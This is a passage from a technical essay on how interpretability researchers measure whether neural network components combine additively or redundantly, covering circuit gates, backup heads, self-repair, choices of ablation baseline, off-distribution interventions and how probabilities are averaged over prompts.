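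Part of this agreement follows from how the edges were sorted. OR edges are those the noising search left out, so removing one should have little effect. The AND result is more informative because the noising search does not guarantee that the second removal will be harmless.

Chen and colleagues compared the gates with the roles that Wang and colleagues had assigned to the heads. AND gates mostly combined inputs with different roles. For example, a head that helps detect the repeated name needed input both from heads that detect a duplicate and from heads that pass on information about the previous token. OR gates almost always combined inputs with the same role, which suggests those inputs are interchangeable. ADDER gates often combined MLP outputs, or shallow layers with deep ones. This comparison covers only one circuit-finding method on one task, but it makes the gate labels more credible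 because the sorting into gates did not use the heads' roles.

The three name movers feed the final output through an ADDER gate. Removing the edge from L9H9 to the output leaves the later heads' inputs unchanged, so the backup heads don't compensate. The removal therefore measures only L9H9's direct effect, which should be nearly additive in logits. This may help explain the apparent conflict with the results of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who found that denoising L9H9 had almost nine times the effect of noising it, as one would expect of a component in an OR. The corrupted prompts also differed, with Chen and colleagues changing only the repeated name and Vaidyanathan and colleagues changing all the names.

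ADDER gates also contributed the most to the output. Across tasks and methods, replacing a whole ADDER gate changed the KL divergence significantly more than replacing an AND or OR gate, and the latter two had similar effects. This partly supports the view that components mostly add. However, an edge must have a sizeable effect in both searches to count as ADDER, but in only one to count as AND or OR, so the sorting itself would tend to put the strongest edges in ADDER gates.

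### What the labels depend on

The number of edges of each type varies with the circuit-finding method. ACDC, which tests edges one by one and deletes those whose removal has little effect, found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges. EdgePruning, which learns which edges to keep, found far more ADDER edges than AND or OR edges. Chen and colleagues explain that EdgePruning tends to keep edges with a large individual effect, while an AND gate with two edges splits its effect between them. We therefore can't infer from these proportions how common each kind of combination is in GPT-2 small.

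The labels also depend on a threshold, because ACDC deletes an edge if removing it changes the KL divergence by less than a set amount. In the running example, denoising A or B alone changes the KL divergence from the corrupted run by 0.45. The effect of noising depends on the joint probability. If we test each component separately and use the same threshold in both directions, the labels are:

| Joint probability | KL change from noising A | Label at threshold 0.05 | Label at 0.2 | Label at 0.4 |
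|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (effects add in probability) | 0.60 | ADDER | ADDER | ADDER |
| 0.93 (effects add in logits) | 0.36 | ADDER | ADDER | OR |
| 0.775 (noisy-OR) | 0.11 | ADDER | OR | OR |
| 0.55 (either is enough) | 0 | OR | OR | OR |

Two components that add perfectly in logits look like an OR gate at a threshold of 0.4, and two independent causes in Cheng's sense look like an ADDER at 0.05. Chen and colleagues choose noising and denoising circuits of equal size instead of using one threshold for both, because they found the fewest signs of mislabelling when a noising circuit of 100 edges was paired with a denoising circuit of about the same size. Matching the sizes prevents one search from being much stricter than the other, but the researcher still chooses the overall size, and the labels depend on that choice.

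A search that deletes edges permanently can also classify identical edges differently. Suppose A and B are identical, the joint probability is 0.775 and the threshold is 0.2. The noising search tests A first and deletes it because the change is only 0.11. With A gone, removing B would cause a further change of 1.17, so the search keeps B. The denoising search keeps both. The sorting rule therefore classifies A as an OR edge and B as an ADDER edge. Chen and colleagues note that such searches keep one edge of each OR gate, and that the search order determines which one.

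They use this arbitrariness as evidence of redundancy. They ran each method with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which the resulting circuits disagreed. For circuits of 1,000 edges on the Mary and John task, the circuits EdgePruning found by noising alone disagreed on about 90 more edges than those it found by combining noising and denoising. A noising search that picks one of several interchangeable edges at random would produce this difference. But the combined version of EdgePruning averages two sets of results, which would also reduce random variation.

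### Two causes at once, or one in reserve

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses an example from philosophy to distinguish two kinds of redundancy. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit it at the same moment, the breakage is overdetermined, because either rock alone would have broken the bottle. If Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, this is preemption, because her throw prevents Billy's from having the effect it would otherwise have had.

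Overdetermination can arise in a network when two neurons each push a later unit close to its maximum. The two earlier heads E and F, which act through a later head's attention, are nearly a case of overdetermination, because removing either one has little effect while removing both has a large effect. In preemption, the active component also prevents the other from having its effect. Mueller counts the backup heads in GPT-2 small as an example of preemption.

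Only overdetermination corresponds to an OR gate with both inputs active, and denoising can find both inputs. Denoising can miss a preempted cause, because if a backup is completely inactive in the clean run, pasting its clean activation into the corrupted run restores nothing. Mueller recommends injecting high activations into inactive components as well as ablating active ones. He also writes that ordinary ablation would find the primary component in a case of preemption, but this is true only if the backup compensates incompletely. If the backup compensated fully, ablating the primary component would not change the output.

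Mueller concedes that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He writes that when several components cause the same effect, their contributions will often add, so each component has a measurable effect of its own. He still expects redundancy to matter, because networks usually keep working after researchers prune many of their weights.

Some later results come closer to overdetermination, but they are better evidence of partial redundancy than of two components that would each be enough alone. Chen and colleagues' OR gates join inputs that are active together and share a role, but the labels depend on the threshold. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated MLP1 and MLP2 in GPT-2 small on the task about wars. The two MLPs do some of the same work, but removing either one alone has a sizeable effect. Both results are from a small model.

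### How much later layers restore

Evidence for components held in reserve is stronger. Self-repair occurs when later components change their output after an ablation and restore part of the lost behaviour. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied it in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they compared its direct effect on the top answer's logit with the drop in that logit when they ablated the layer. The drop was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts, although they had expected it to be at least as large because ablation also deprives later layers of information.

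When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, later layers partly compensated. For example, attention layer 20 contributed more than usual when layer 18 was ablated. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these changes made up for about 70% of the ablated layer's direct contribution. Ablating a layer that directly added 2 logits would therefore lower the answer's logit by only about 0.6. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads result from dropout, a training method that randomly disables units, but this model compensated even though it was trained without dropout.

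In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They defined self-repair as the difference between the change in the right token's logit and the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many late heads showed some self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original effect, so ablating the head raised the right token's logit. Researchers therefore can't correct for self-repair by dividing every measured effect by a fixed number, such as 0.3, which would work if later layers always restored 70%.

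Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of the repair of direct effects to layer normalisation, because ablating a head usually shrinks the final divisor. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it,

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × Δdirect,

when no other component reacts. Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ablation makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the loss.

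The size of this repair depends on the metric. The average logit difference on the Mary and John task is 3.56, so the same 2% would restore only 0.07. This is a reason to use logit differences whether or not components are additive. Part of the remaining repair came from small sets of MLP neurons that normally cancel what earlier components write but stop after an ablation. The neurons involved varied by prompt.

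### Why a backup is not an independent cause

A backup head resembles one input to an OR gate, since the network can produce the answer with either the primary head or the backup. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of such heads as OR gates that lose some of the effect. But a noisy-OR model also requires each cause to succeed equally often whether or not the other is active.

In the running example, suppose A is the primary component and B is a backup that is fully dormant while A is active. Removing B while A is active changes nothing, so the probability with both present is 0.55. Without A, B raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.55. B's causal power is therefore 0.5 without A and 0 with it. Under noisy-OR, its power would be 0.5 in both cases.

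To distinguish a backup from an independent cause, a researcher can remove A while holding B at its output from the intact network. If the two act independently, holding B fixed makes no difference, because B's output never depended on A. If B is a backup, holding it fixed prevents it from compensating for the loss of A. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on the Mary and John task in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three name movers alone lowered the logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. When the researchers also held fixed the heads that their method had identified as backups, the logit difference fell sharply. So the independence assumption fails for at least some of these heads, whatever their joint effect looks like.

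Their method ranks each head by how much its ablation effect grows after the name movers are removed. It ranked a randomly chosen backup head from Wang and colleagues' list above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that tested only the intact network. When other sets of three heads were removed instead, at similar depths and with similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than chance. The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

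Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and effect when ablated alone as an irrelevant component. This affects every measure of strength equally, because an effect of zero is zero on every scale. The same scoring method predicted repair in 11 of 12 further cases. The heads it selected also completed circuits better than random heads did in all eight models they tested outside the GPT-2 family, although random heads are a fairly weak baseline.

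### Backups that were never switched off

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most backup components respond continuously to the signal they compensate for, even in the intact network, rather than switching on only after a failure. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the preference for the right verdict. Ahmad and colleagues changed these neurons' values in steps from those on a true statement to those on a matching false one, or the reverse, and measured what later components contributed at each step.

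A switch would do nothing until the signal had fallen far enough. Instead, the contributions changed along nearly straight lines:

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where λ is 1 in the intact network and −1 when the neurons take the opposite statement's value. Of the 81 later components that the neurons could influence, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. For 52 of them it was negative, so they opposed the signal and relaxed as it weakened. Lines fitted to three values of λ predicted the results at two intermediate values with a typical error of 9% of each component's range.

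Even when components respond linearly to each other, the effects of ablating them separately do not add up to the effect of ablating them together, measured in logits. Suppose A contributes 2 logits and B contributes 2 − 0.7 × (A's contribution), which is 0.6, for a total of 2.6. Removing A lets B rise to 2, so the total falls by 0.6. Removing B also lowers the total by 0.6. Removing both lowers it by 2.6, which is 1.4 more than the sum of the separate losses. A researcher would probably conclude that A and B substitute for each other and that B takes over when A fails, even though everything in this network is linear. The extra loss of 1.4 occurs because removing B also removes its response to A.

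Comparing noising with denoising would not reveal this. If the constant 2 in B's formula comes from the clean prompt and is 0 for the corrupted one, denoising A and denoising B each gain 0.6. Noising and denoising then agree exactly, and the INT of each component is zero. Chen and colleagues' rule, applied to whole components, would label both as ADDER, even though the joint ablation would look like an OR.

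The evidence for Ahmad and colleagues' linear law comes mainly from one task, and they chose the later components by whether the components' weights favour or suppress words about truth. The law also fails when the signal is pushed well beyond its natural range. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, all with negative slopes. Their finding is also consistent with the argument about layer normalisation, since they measured a difference in logits and rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked.

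Some repair is less direct. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports what happened in Pythia-410M when ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, were removed one after another. As more were removed, the backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress the retrieved answer almost completely stopped doing so. In a separate test, the researchers left the retrieval heads running and removed their direct contribution only from the inputs of selected later heads. The suppressing heads still suppressed the answer less, but the backup heads did not take over. The backup heads must therefore depend on something besides what they receive directly from the retrieval heads, such as changes in the components between them.

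## Whether an ablation or patch removes one cause and leaves the rest alone

Self-repair can make two runs differ by more than a single component, and so can the value the researcher substitutes for that component. Any measure of a component's strength needs a state that counts as its absence, an intervention that changes nothing else, and a network that otherwise works normally. Switching from probability to logits or noisy-OR won't fix an experiment that fails to meet these conditions.

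### What stands for absence

A head in a transformer always outputs some vector, so the researcher has to choose which vector represents the head's absence. A drug trial doesn't require this choice, because patients in the control group don't take the drug.

Suppose a component has an activation of 4 on half of all prompts and 0 on the other half. A later unit turns an activation a into max(0, a − 2) logits for the right answer, so on a prompt where a is 4, it adds 2 logits. The measured cost of removing the component on that prompt depends on the replacement:

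| Replacement | What counts as absence | Value in place of 4 | Unit's output | Average loss in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | The component writes nothing | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Mean | It writes its average over all prompts | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Noise of one standard deviation | It writes its usual value, disturbed at random | 2 or 6 | 0 or 4 | 0 |
| Resampling | It writes what it would on a random prompt | 0 or 4 | 0 or 2 | 1 |
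| Optimal | It writes the constant that does the least damage over all prompts | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The mean and resampling give different results because the unit is nonlinear. Mean ablation applies the unit to the average activation, while resampling averages the unit's outputs:

f(E[a]) = f(2) = 0, but E[f(a)] = (0 + 2) / 2 = 1.

If the unit computed min(a, 2) instead, its clean output would still be 2 and resampling would still lower it by 1 logit on average, but mean ablation would leave it unchanged. So mean ablation can have a larger or smaller effect than resampling, depending on which way the function curves. The two methods are guaranteed to give the same average output only if the function is linear over the range of activations. The mean in this example is also a value that the component never takes.

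Zero and mean ablation happen to agree here, but they often don't. If a component writes the same vector on every prompt, and that vector adds 2 logits to the right answer, zero ablation removes those 2 logits. Mean, resample and optimal ablation don't lower the logit, because they only remove what varies between prompts. Whether this component contributes to the answer depends on whether a constant effect counts as a contribution.

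Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call a method total ablation if the replacement value is independent of the prompt. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all qualify. Adding noise doesn't, because the noisy value still carries information about the original. Patching from a matched prompt doesn't either, because the corrupted prompt usually shares most of its words with the clean one.

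The information that noise leaves behind can make an effect appear spread over more layers. Li and Janson tested this on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They hid the subject of a sentence with either noise or an optimal constant (optimal ablation), then restored groups of five attention layers at the last token. Noise lowered the right answer's probability from 30.6% to 12.3%, and the optimal constant lowered it to 8.7%. Recovery was more concentrated after optimal ablation, where restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while no group recovered more than 20.2% after noise. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% after optimal ablation and 7.0% after noise.

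### Deleting information and inserting misleading information

Li and Janson measure a component's importance by how well the network could do at best without it. A replacement value can do harm by deleting information about the prompt that later components need, or by inserting information, which they call spoofing. For example, a head that carries the name "Mary" might carry "Susan" after resampling, so later components would work with a wrong name instead of a missing one. The inserted information can also contradict what the other components carry, producing a combination that did not occur in training.

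Only deletion measures what the component contributed. In the running example, suppose A and B combine by noisy-OR, so that removing A should lower the probability from 0.775 to 0.55. If the replacement value also makes the wrong answer more likely, that probability might instead fall to 0.40. A's effect then appears to be 0.375 instead of 0.225 in probability and 1.64 instead of 1.04 in logits, and its causal power 0.625 instead of 0.5.

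Optimal ablation tries to minimise spoofing by searching for the constant

a* = argmin_a E_x [ loss(network with A set to a, intact network) ],

where the loss is the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions. Li and Janson find a* by gradient descent, starting from the mean. No total ablation can have a lower expected loss, since a random replacement is a mixture of constants and the average over a mixture can't beat its best member.

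We can see the difference in the toy unit above by measuring squared error in logits instead of KL divergence. Zero, mean and resample ablation each give an average error of 2 over all prompts. The optimal value, 3, makes the unit output 1, halfway between its two normal outputs, and reduces the average error to 1.

On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, most of the measured damage seems to come from the replacement value. For the median head or MLP, optimal ablation caused 11.1% as much loss as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. Li and Janson attribute all the extra loss from the other methods to spoofing, because all these methods remove the same information.

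Optimal ablation has the lowest loss by definition, so its low loss can't show that it measures importance better. Li and Janson also compared each method's ranking of components with a ranking from patching, where they replaced activations with those from a prompt that has different names. They regard this kind of patching as the best of the earlier options because it keeps most of the context consistent. The rank correlation with patching was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. The comparison supports optimal ablation only to the extent that patching is a good standard.

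The replacement value also affects judgements about whole circuits. Li and Janson ablated everything outside the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. Under optimal ablation, the circuit looked close to the best possible for its size, since the best one they found with the same number of connections had a loss only 29% lower. Under the other ablation methods, automatic searches found smaller circuits with losses 84% to 85% lower. The hand-found circuit may therefore look weak under those methods partly because the replacement values outside it are misleading.

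Optimal ablation may have no neutral value to find if a component always conveys specific information. The search may also find a constant that makes the network solve the task by a mechanism it didn't previously use. Li and Janson think this is unlikely on complex tasks, because dormant mechanisms would waste capacity. But GPT-2 small has backup heads for the task they tested, so it could happen.

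Ablating several components raises a further difficulty. Li and Janson optimise all the constants together, because the best value for one component depends on which others are missing. Suppose A and B are both 1 on half the prompts and both −1 on the rest, and a later unit outputs A × B, which is always 1. If only A is ablated, its best constant is 0 and the squared error is 1. The same holds for B. If both are ablated, setting both to 1 restores the output, so the error is 0. Ablating B as well as A seems to undo the harm, but A's "absent" value also changed from 0 to 1. The rules of combination all compare p_0, p_A, p_B and p_AB on the assumption that absence means the same thing each time, so researchers need to fix the constants in advance.

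Zero ablation would accurately measure the effect of deleting a component in a network trained with dropout. Dropout sets disabled units to zero, so the network learns to treat zero as a sign that a component is missing. But Li and Janson point out that dropout also encourages networks to spread the same computation over many components. That would make the components' roles harder to tell apart.

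### Activations the network never produces

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, studied how far interventions push activations away from those the network produces naturally. In a simple case, a layer has two neurons whose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Patching the first neuron's value from (1, 0) into (0, 1), both on the circle's edge, gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle at a distance of 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that patching neurons in this way can always produce such points unless every combination of the neurons' natural values also occurs naturally. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes meets this condition.

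They then measured three methods on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The first adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation. The second replaces an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. The third, distributed alignment search, learns which directions encode a variable and swaps the activations' values along those directions between prompts.

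For each method, they measured how far the altered activations were from natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points of one cloud must move to turn it into another. With all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two natural samples. The experiments didn't cover zero ablation, mean ablation or the patching of whole heads, which are the sources of most of the evidence about combining effects.

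An intervention can move an activation far without being misleading. If the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W and the intervention adds a vector v with Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so the next layer's result is unchanged. A change can also be harmless if later layers respond only to a value's sign and the sign stays the same. Whether a change matters also depends on the claim, since a change that leaves the final answer intact may still invalidate a claim about an intermediate step.

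Other changes activate hidden pathways, which are parts of the network that stay inactive on natural inputs of the kind under study. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that reads four numbers and assigns class A if the summed output of three hidden units is positive:

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first case: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
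| Class A, second case: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, first case: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, second case: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B case plus the average difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B case plus the average difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), changes the network's answer to A in both B cases. In the first case, this works only through unit 3, which no natural input activates. In the second, it works through unit 1, which natural A inputs also activate. A researcher who looked only at the answers would count both cases as evidence for the same mechanism.

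As a check, Grant and colleagues suggest projecting the altered activation back into the region between the natural class A points. The score then falls to 0, which they take to confirm that the original effect came from the unnatural activation. The check is not decisive, because the projection lands on (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the midpoint of the two A cases, which is also not a natural activation in this example. Its score is 0 even though both A cases have positive scores, so averaging can lose a property that every example shares. Mean ablation has the same problem.

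A hidden pathway may have no visible effect until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the first altered B case stays in class A while a separate context signal is below 0.75 and switches to a third class above that. On natural inputs, the signal would have to exceed 1 to cause this switch. Testing the intervention in only a few contexts could easily miss the difference.

Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty to the training of distributed alignment search. For each altered activation, they average natural activations in which the relevant variables have the intended values, and penalise the distance from that average. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering the method's accuracy. In a synthetic test, training on the penalty alone instead of the usual objective reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007,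 and the learned directions transferred better to classes outside the training set. The penalty requires a learned intervention and labels for the variables, so it offers little help to someone ablating a head. Grant and colleagues also stress that a smaller distance doesn't rule out an active hidden pathway, and that they have no general test for harmful changes.

Li and Janson doubt that interventions on internal components should have to stay within the natural distribution. The value of one neuron is usually almost determined by the others in its layer, so replacing it nearly always creates a combination that no prompt produces. Some of these combinations are harmless, and a natural activation can still give the network wrong information if it comes from another prompt. Their objection to a blanket rule seems right, but optimal ablation searches for whichever constant best preserves the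 output, including constants that work through a hidden pathway. Its users therefore have particular reason to check which later units become active.

### A component's contrast and its level

Different replacement values would give different results even in a network whose components never interacted. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for an idealised network in which each component i writes a fixed direction, multiplied by a coefficient α_i(x) that depends on the prompt x. The sign of a linear score decides the answer, and β_i is the amount by which one unit of component i's direction changes the score. Then

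patching i from prompt A into prompt B changes the score by β_i [α_i(x_A) − α_i(x_B)],

ablating i on prompt B changes the score by −β_i α_i(x_B).

Patching measures the component's contrast between two prompts, and ablation measures its full contribution on one. Neither quantity sets a limit on the other.

Suppose only two such components affect a network's score. On prompt B each contributes −0.5, so the score is −1, and on prompt A each contributes 1, so the score is 2. Patching one component from A into B gives −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, which flips the answer. Ablating one component on B gives −0.5, which leaves the answer unchanged. Patching suggests that either component is enough to change the answer, while ablation suggests that neither is needed to keep it. Self-repair produces similar results, but here neither component compensates for the other.

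The results differ because the replacement values differ, not because Khemais performs ablation by editing the network's weights. He proves that, for a single component, the edit has the same effect on any given prompt as removing the same directions from that component's output during the run. In this additive network, replacing the coefficient α(x) with r changes the score by β [r − α(x)]. Zero ablation sets r to 0, mean ablation sets it to the average coefficient and patching sets it to the coefficient on the other prompt. So if effects add in logits, A's effect doesn't depend on B, but it still depends on the choice of r.

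The evidence from trained networks is limited to small transformers on synthetic recall tasks. In one transformer, patching a single MLP moved the score by a median of 1.043 times the score gap between the paired prompts and changed the top answer for 85% of pairs. Removing the corresponding directions from the MLP's weights still left 57% of the answers correct. These results match the prediction, but only for one component of one network.

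Khemais also tested the assumption that removing one component leaves the others' outputs unchanged. It fails even within a single transformer layer, because the MLP's input includes the attention heads' output. Across 39 combinations of network and ablated components, the additive model predicted the answers less well when the interactions it left out were larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83. The first 14 combinations seemed to show a clear gap between good and bad predictions, but the gap disappeared when Khemais tested the other 25, and he withdrew the claim that it existed.

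### Present, absent or somewhere in between

Noisy-OR and causal power treat a cause as either present or absent, but most activations vary continuously. Researchers who use them have to pick one activation level to count as present and another to count as absent, and the result depends on how far apart the two levels are.

In the running example, moving A all the way from its corrupted to its clean value raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.55. Suppose A's effect is proportional to the distance moved, either in logits or on the noisy-OR scale:

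| Distance moved | Probability, linear in logits | Power | Probability, linear in −ln(1 − p) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Full | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Double | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.775 | 0.75 |

A's causal power ranges from 0.19 to 0.92, so it depends on the pair of activation values, not only on the component. The probabilities in the last row match the predictions for restoring both A and B, because doubling A's change has the same effect as adding an identical component. Varying A alone may still not reveal the right functional form, because B may influence the answer by another route and a doubled change may lie outside A's natural range. Grant and colleagues note that some published experiments multiply feature values by up to 15.

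Ahmad and colleagues found nearly straight lines, which suggests that two levels can sometimes be an adequate summary, as long as both lie within the natural range. But Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions that grew with the distance moved, so a report of a component's strength or interaction should give the two levels it compares.

Features found by sparse autoencoders come closer to being present or absent, because each has an activation of zero on most tokens. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to one word and its variants. To remove an active feature, they subtracted its direction, multiplied by its activation, from the residual stream. In 178 of the 208 layers they tested across several models and autoencoders, this lowered the word's logit significantly more than removing other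 features of similar strength.

The size of the activation still mattered. In Gemma-2-2B, the advantage over the control features, on a rank-based scale from −1 to 1, was 0.27 to 0.43 for the quarter of features with the weakest activations and 0.69 to 0.83 for the quarter with the strongest. This fits a graded effect, but it compares different features rather than one feature at several strengths.

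Cho and colleagues also varied the number of features that an autoencoder may use at once, which they call a dose-response analysis. With a limit of 25, removing a single-word feature lowered the word's logit by 0.152 on average. With a limit of 100, it lowered it by only 0.036, probably because more features can share the same information when the limit is higher. Another type of autoencoder showed no such trend. The feature for "al" in layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B had an effect of 0.38 logits in one autoencoder and 2.72 in another. So even when a feature has a clear zero state, the cause being removed also depends on how the autoencoder divides up the activation.

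### What access to the whole computation settles

Neural networks are arguably far better subjects for experiments than patients are. A researcher can run the same prompt with and without overwriting an attention head's activation, and can inspect every weight and activation, so no hidden difference between the two runs can confound the comparison. Li and Janson define ablation as changing the value of one component while holding every other part of the model fixed.

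This reply is correct about ordinary confounding, but "fixed" here refers to the network's weights. Components downstream of the ablated one still recompute their activations, so the ablation itself can make the background differ between the runs.

The replacement value can also act as a cause. In the example where the probability fell to 0.40 instead of 0.55, the new value prevented 27% of the right answers the network would otherwise have given. In Cheng's terms, the run without A contains a preventive cause that the run with A lacks. Seeing every activation may help the researcher detect this cause, but it doesn't remove it.

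Full access also doesn't guarantee that the other assumptions behind causal power are true, such as the assumption that A and B act independently. Researchers can only test these with further experiments.

When researchers measure direct effects, they hold later components at their original outputs, which prevents those components from reacting to the ablation or patch. But those outputs then no longer match the components' inputs, and the network is in a state that no prompt would produce. Trying harder to leave the rest of the network unchanged may therefore move it further from how it normally works.

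## What the probabilities refer to when results are averaged over prompts

A network's forward pass is normally deterministic, so the success probabilities in noisy-OR must come from outside it. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, attributes the randomness in patching results to the choice of inputs and interventions.

The 0.55 in the running example could be the softmax probability on a single prompt, where the randomness comes from sampling a token after the network has finished computing. It could also be the share of prompts that the network answers correctly, in which case the randomness comes from which prompt is drawn. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a measure of the second kind, defining the effect of ablating a circuit as the drop in accuracy.

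### A hundred prompts

Suppose a researcher tests the running example on 100 prompts and scores each answer as right or wrong. The network solves ten prompts with neither component. Restoring A alone solves 45 of the other 90, and so does restoring B alone, so either component raises accuracy from 0.10 to 0.55. Accuracy with both depends on how many prompts the two sets of 45 share and on how many prompts need both components. (This assumes that restoring a second component never spoils a right answer.)

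| Prompts that A and B each solve alone | Prompts that need both | Joint accuracy | Rule that predicts this accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (disjoint sets) | 0 | 1.00 | Effects add in probability |
| 22.5 on average (statistically independent sets) | 0 | 0.775 | Noisy-OR |
| 45 (identical sets) | 0 | 0.55 | Either is enough |
| 22.5 on average | 15.5 | 0.93 | Effects add in logits |
| 45 | 22.5 | 0.775 | Noisy-OR |

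When probability means a share of prompts, the functional form is an assumption about how the prompts A solves overlap with those B solves. Noisy-OR holds if A solves half of the prompts that B solves and half of those that B doesn't, and no prompt needs both. But joint accuracy in the last row is also 0.775, even though A and B solve exactly the same prompts. So a joint accuracy that matches noisy-OR doesn't by itself show that the components act independently.

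Researchers can measure the overlap because they can run the same prompt under any intervention, as Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) note in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. The single-component runs show which prompts A solves and which B solves, so researchers can count the prompts that both solve. They need a joint run only to find the prompts that require both components.

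In some cases there is a good reason to expect independence. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, use the example of Russian roulette. If a person with characteristics x would die of other causes with probability b(x) during a trial, playing once raises that probability to

b(x) + (1 − b(x)) × 1/6.

This is noisy-OR with a causal power of 1/6, and it holds because the bullet's position is independent of the player's health.

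Two heads in the same network need not succeed on unrelated sets of prompts. If some prompts are easier, both heads will tend to succeed on those, and the sets will overlap more than chance predicts. They will overlap less if the network handles different sentence templates with different components. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M use different circuits for different templates of the same task, including the Mary and John task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for 32 variants of four tasks and found that a circuit from one variant often failed on another.

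But circuits with different connections can still do the same job. Franco and colleagues also found template-specific circuits for the Mary and John task, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that they did not test whether those circuits were functionally equivalent. None of this work measures the overlap between the prompts that individual components solve, but it makes independence look like a poor default assumption.

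### One prompt and one draw

On a single prompt, noisy-OR would be natural if A and B each had a separate chance of producing the right answer. But the network combines their effects into one set of logits, and sampling then draws one token.

One way to sample is to draw a random number between 0 and 1 and output the right answer if the number is below that answer's probability. In the running example, this cut-off is 0.10 with neither component restored and 0.55 with either A or B alone, so A alone and B alone produce the right answer on the same draws. If their effects add in logits, restoring both raises the cut-off to 0.93, and another 38% of draws produce the right answer only with both components. With other sampling methods, A alone and B alone may succeed on different draws, but the probability of the right answer with both restored doesn't change, because the logits determine it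 before sampling.

The joint probability on one prompt could still be 0.775, but the second component would then have to add 1.04 logits instead of 2.40. A saturated later layer might cause this, but the randomness of sampling gives no reason to expect it.

### Averaging over unequal prompts

Most papers report averages over many prompts, and some measures of strength depend on whether the researcher averages the effects or the probabilities. Suppose a component raises the probability of the right answer from 0 to 0.20 on one prompt and from 0.90 to 0.98 on another.

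| | Without the component | With it | ΔP | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Average of the two effects | | | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Effect on the average probability | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

ΔP is 0.14 either way, but the average power is about twice the pooled power, which comes from the average probabilities. Colnet and colleagues give the general rule for the survival ratio, which is the probability of failure (the event not occurring) with the cause divided by the probability of failure without it. The pooled ratio is an average of the groups' ratios, weighted by each group's probability of failure without the cause. Power is 1 minus this ratio, so the same weights apply. Here they are 1.00 and 0.10, which makes the pooled power (1.00 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80) / 1.10, or about 0.25. The unweighted average treats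 every prompt equally, while the pooled value is the share of all failures that the component would turn into successes.

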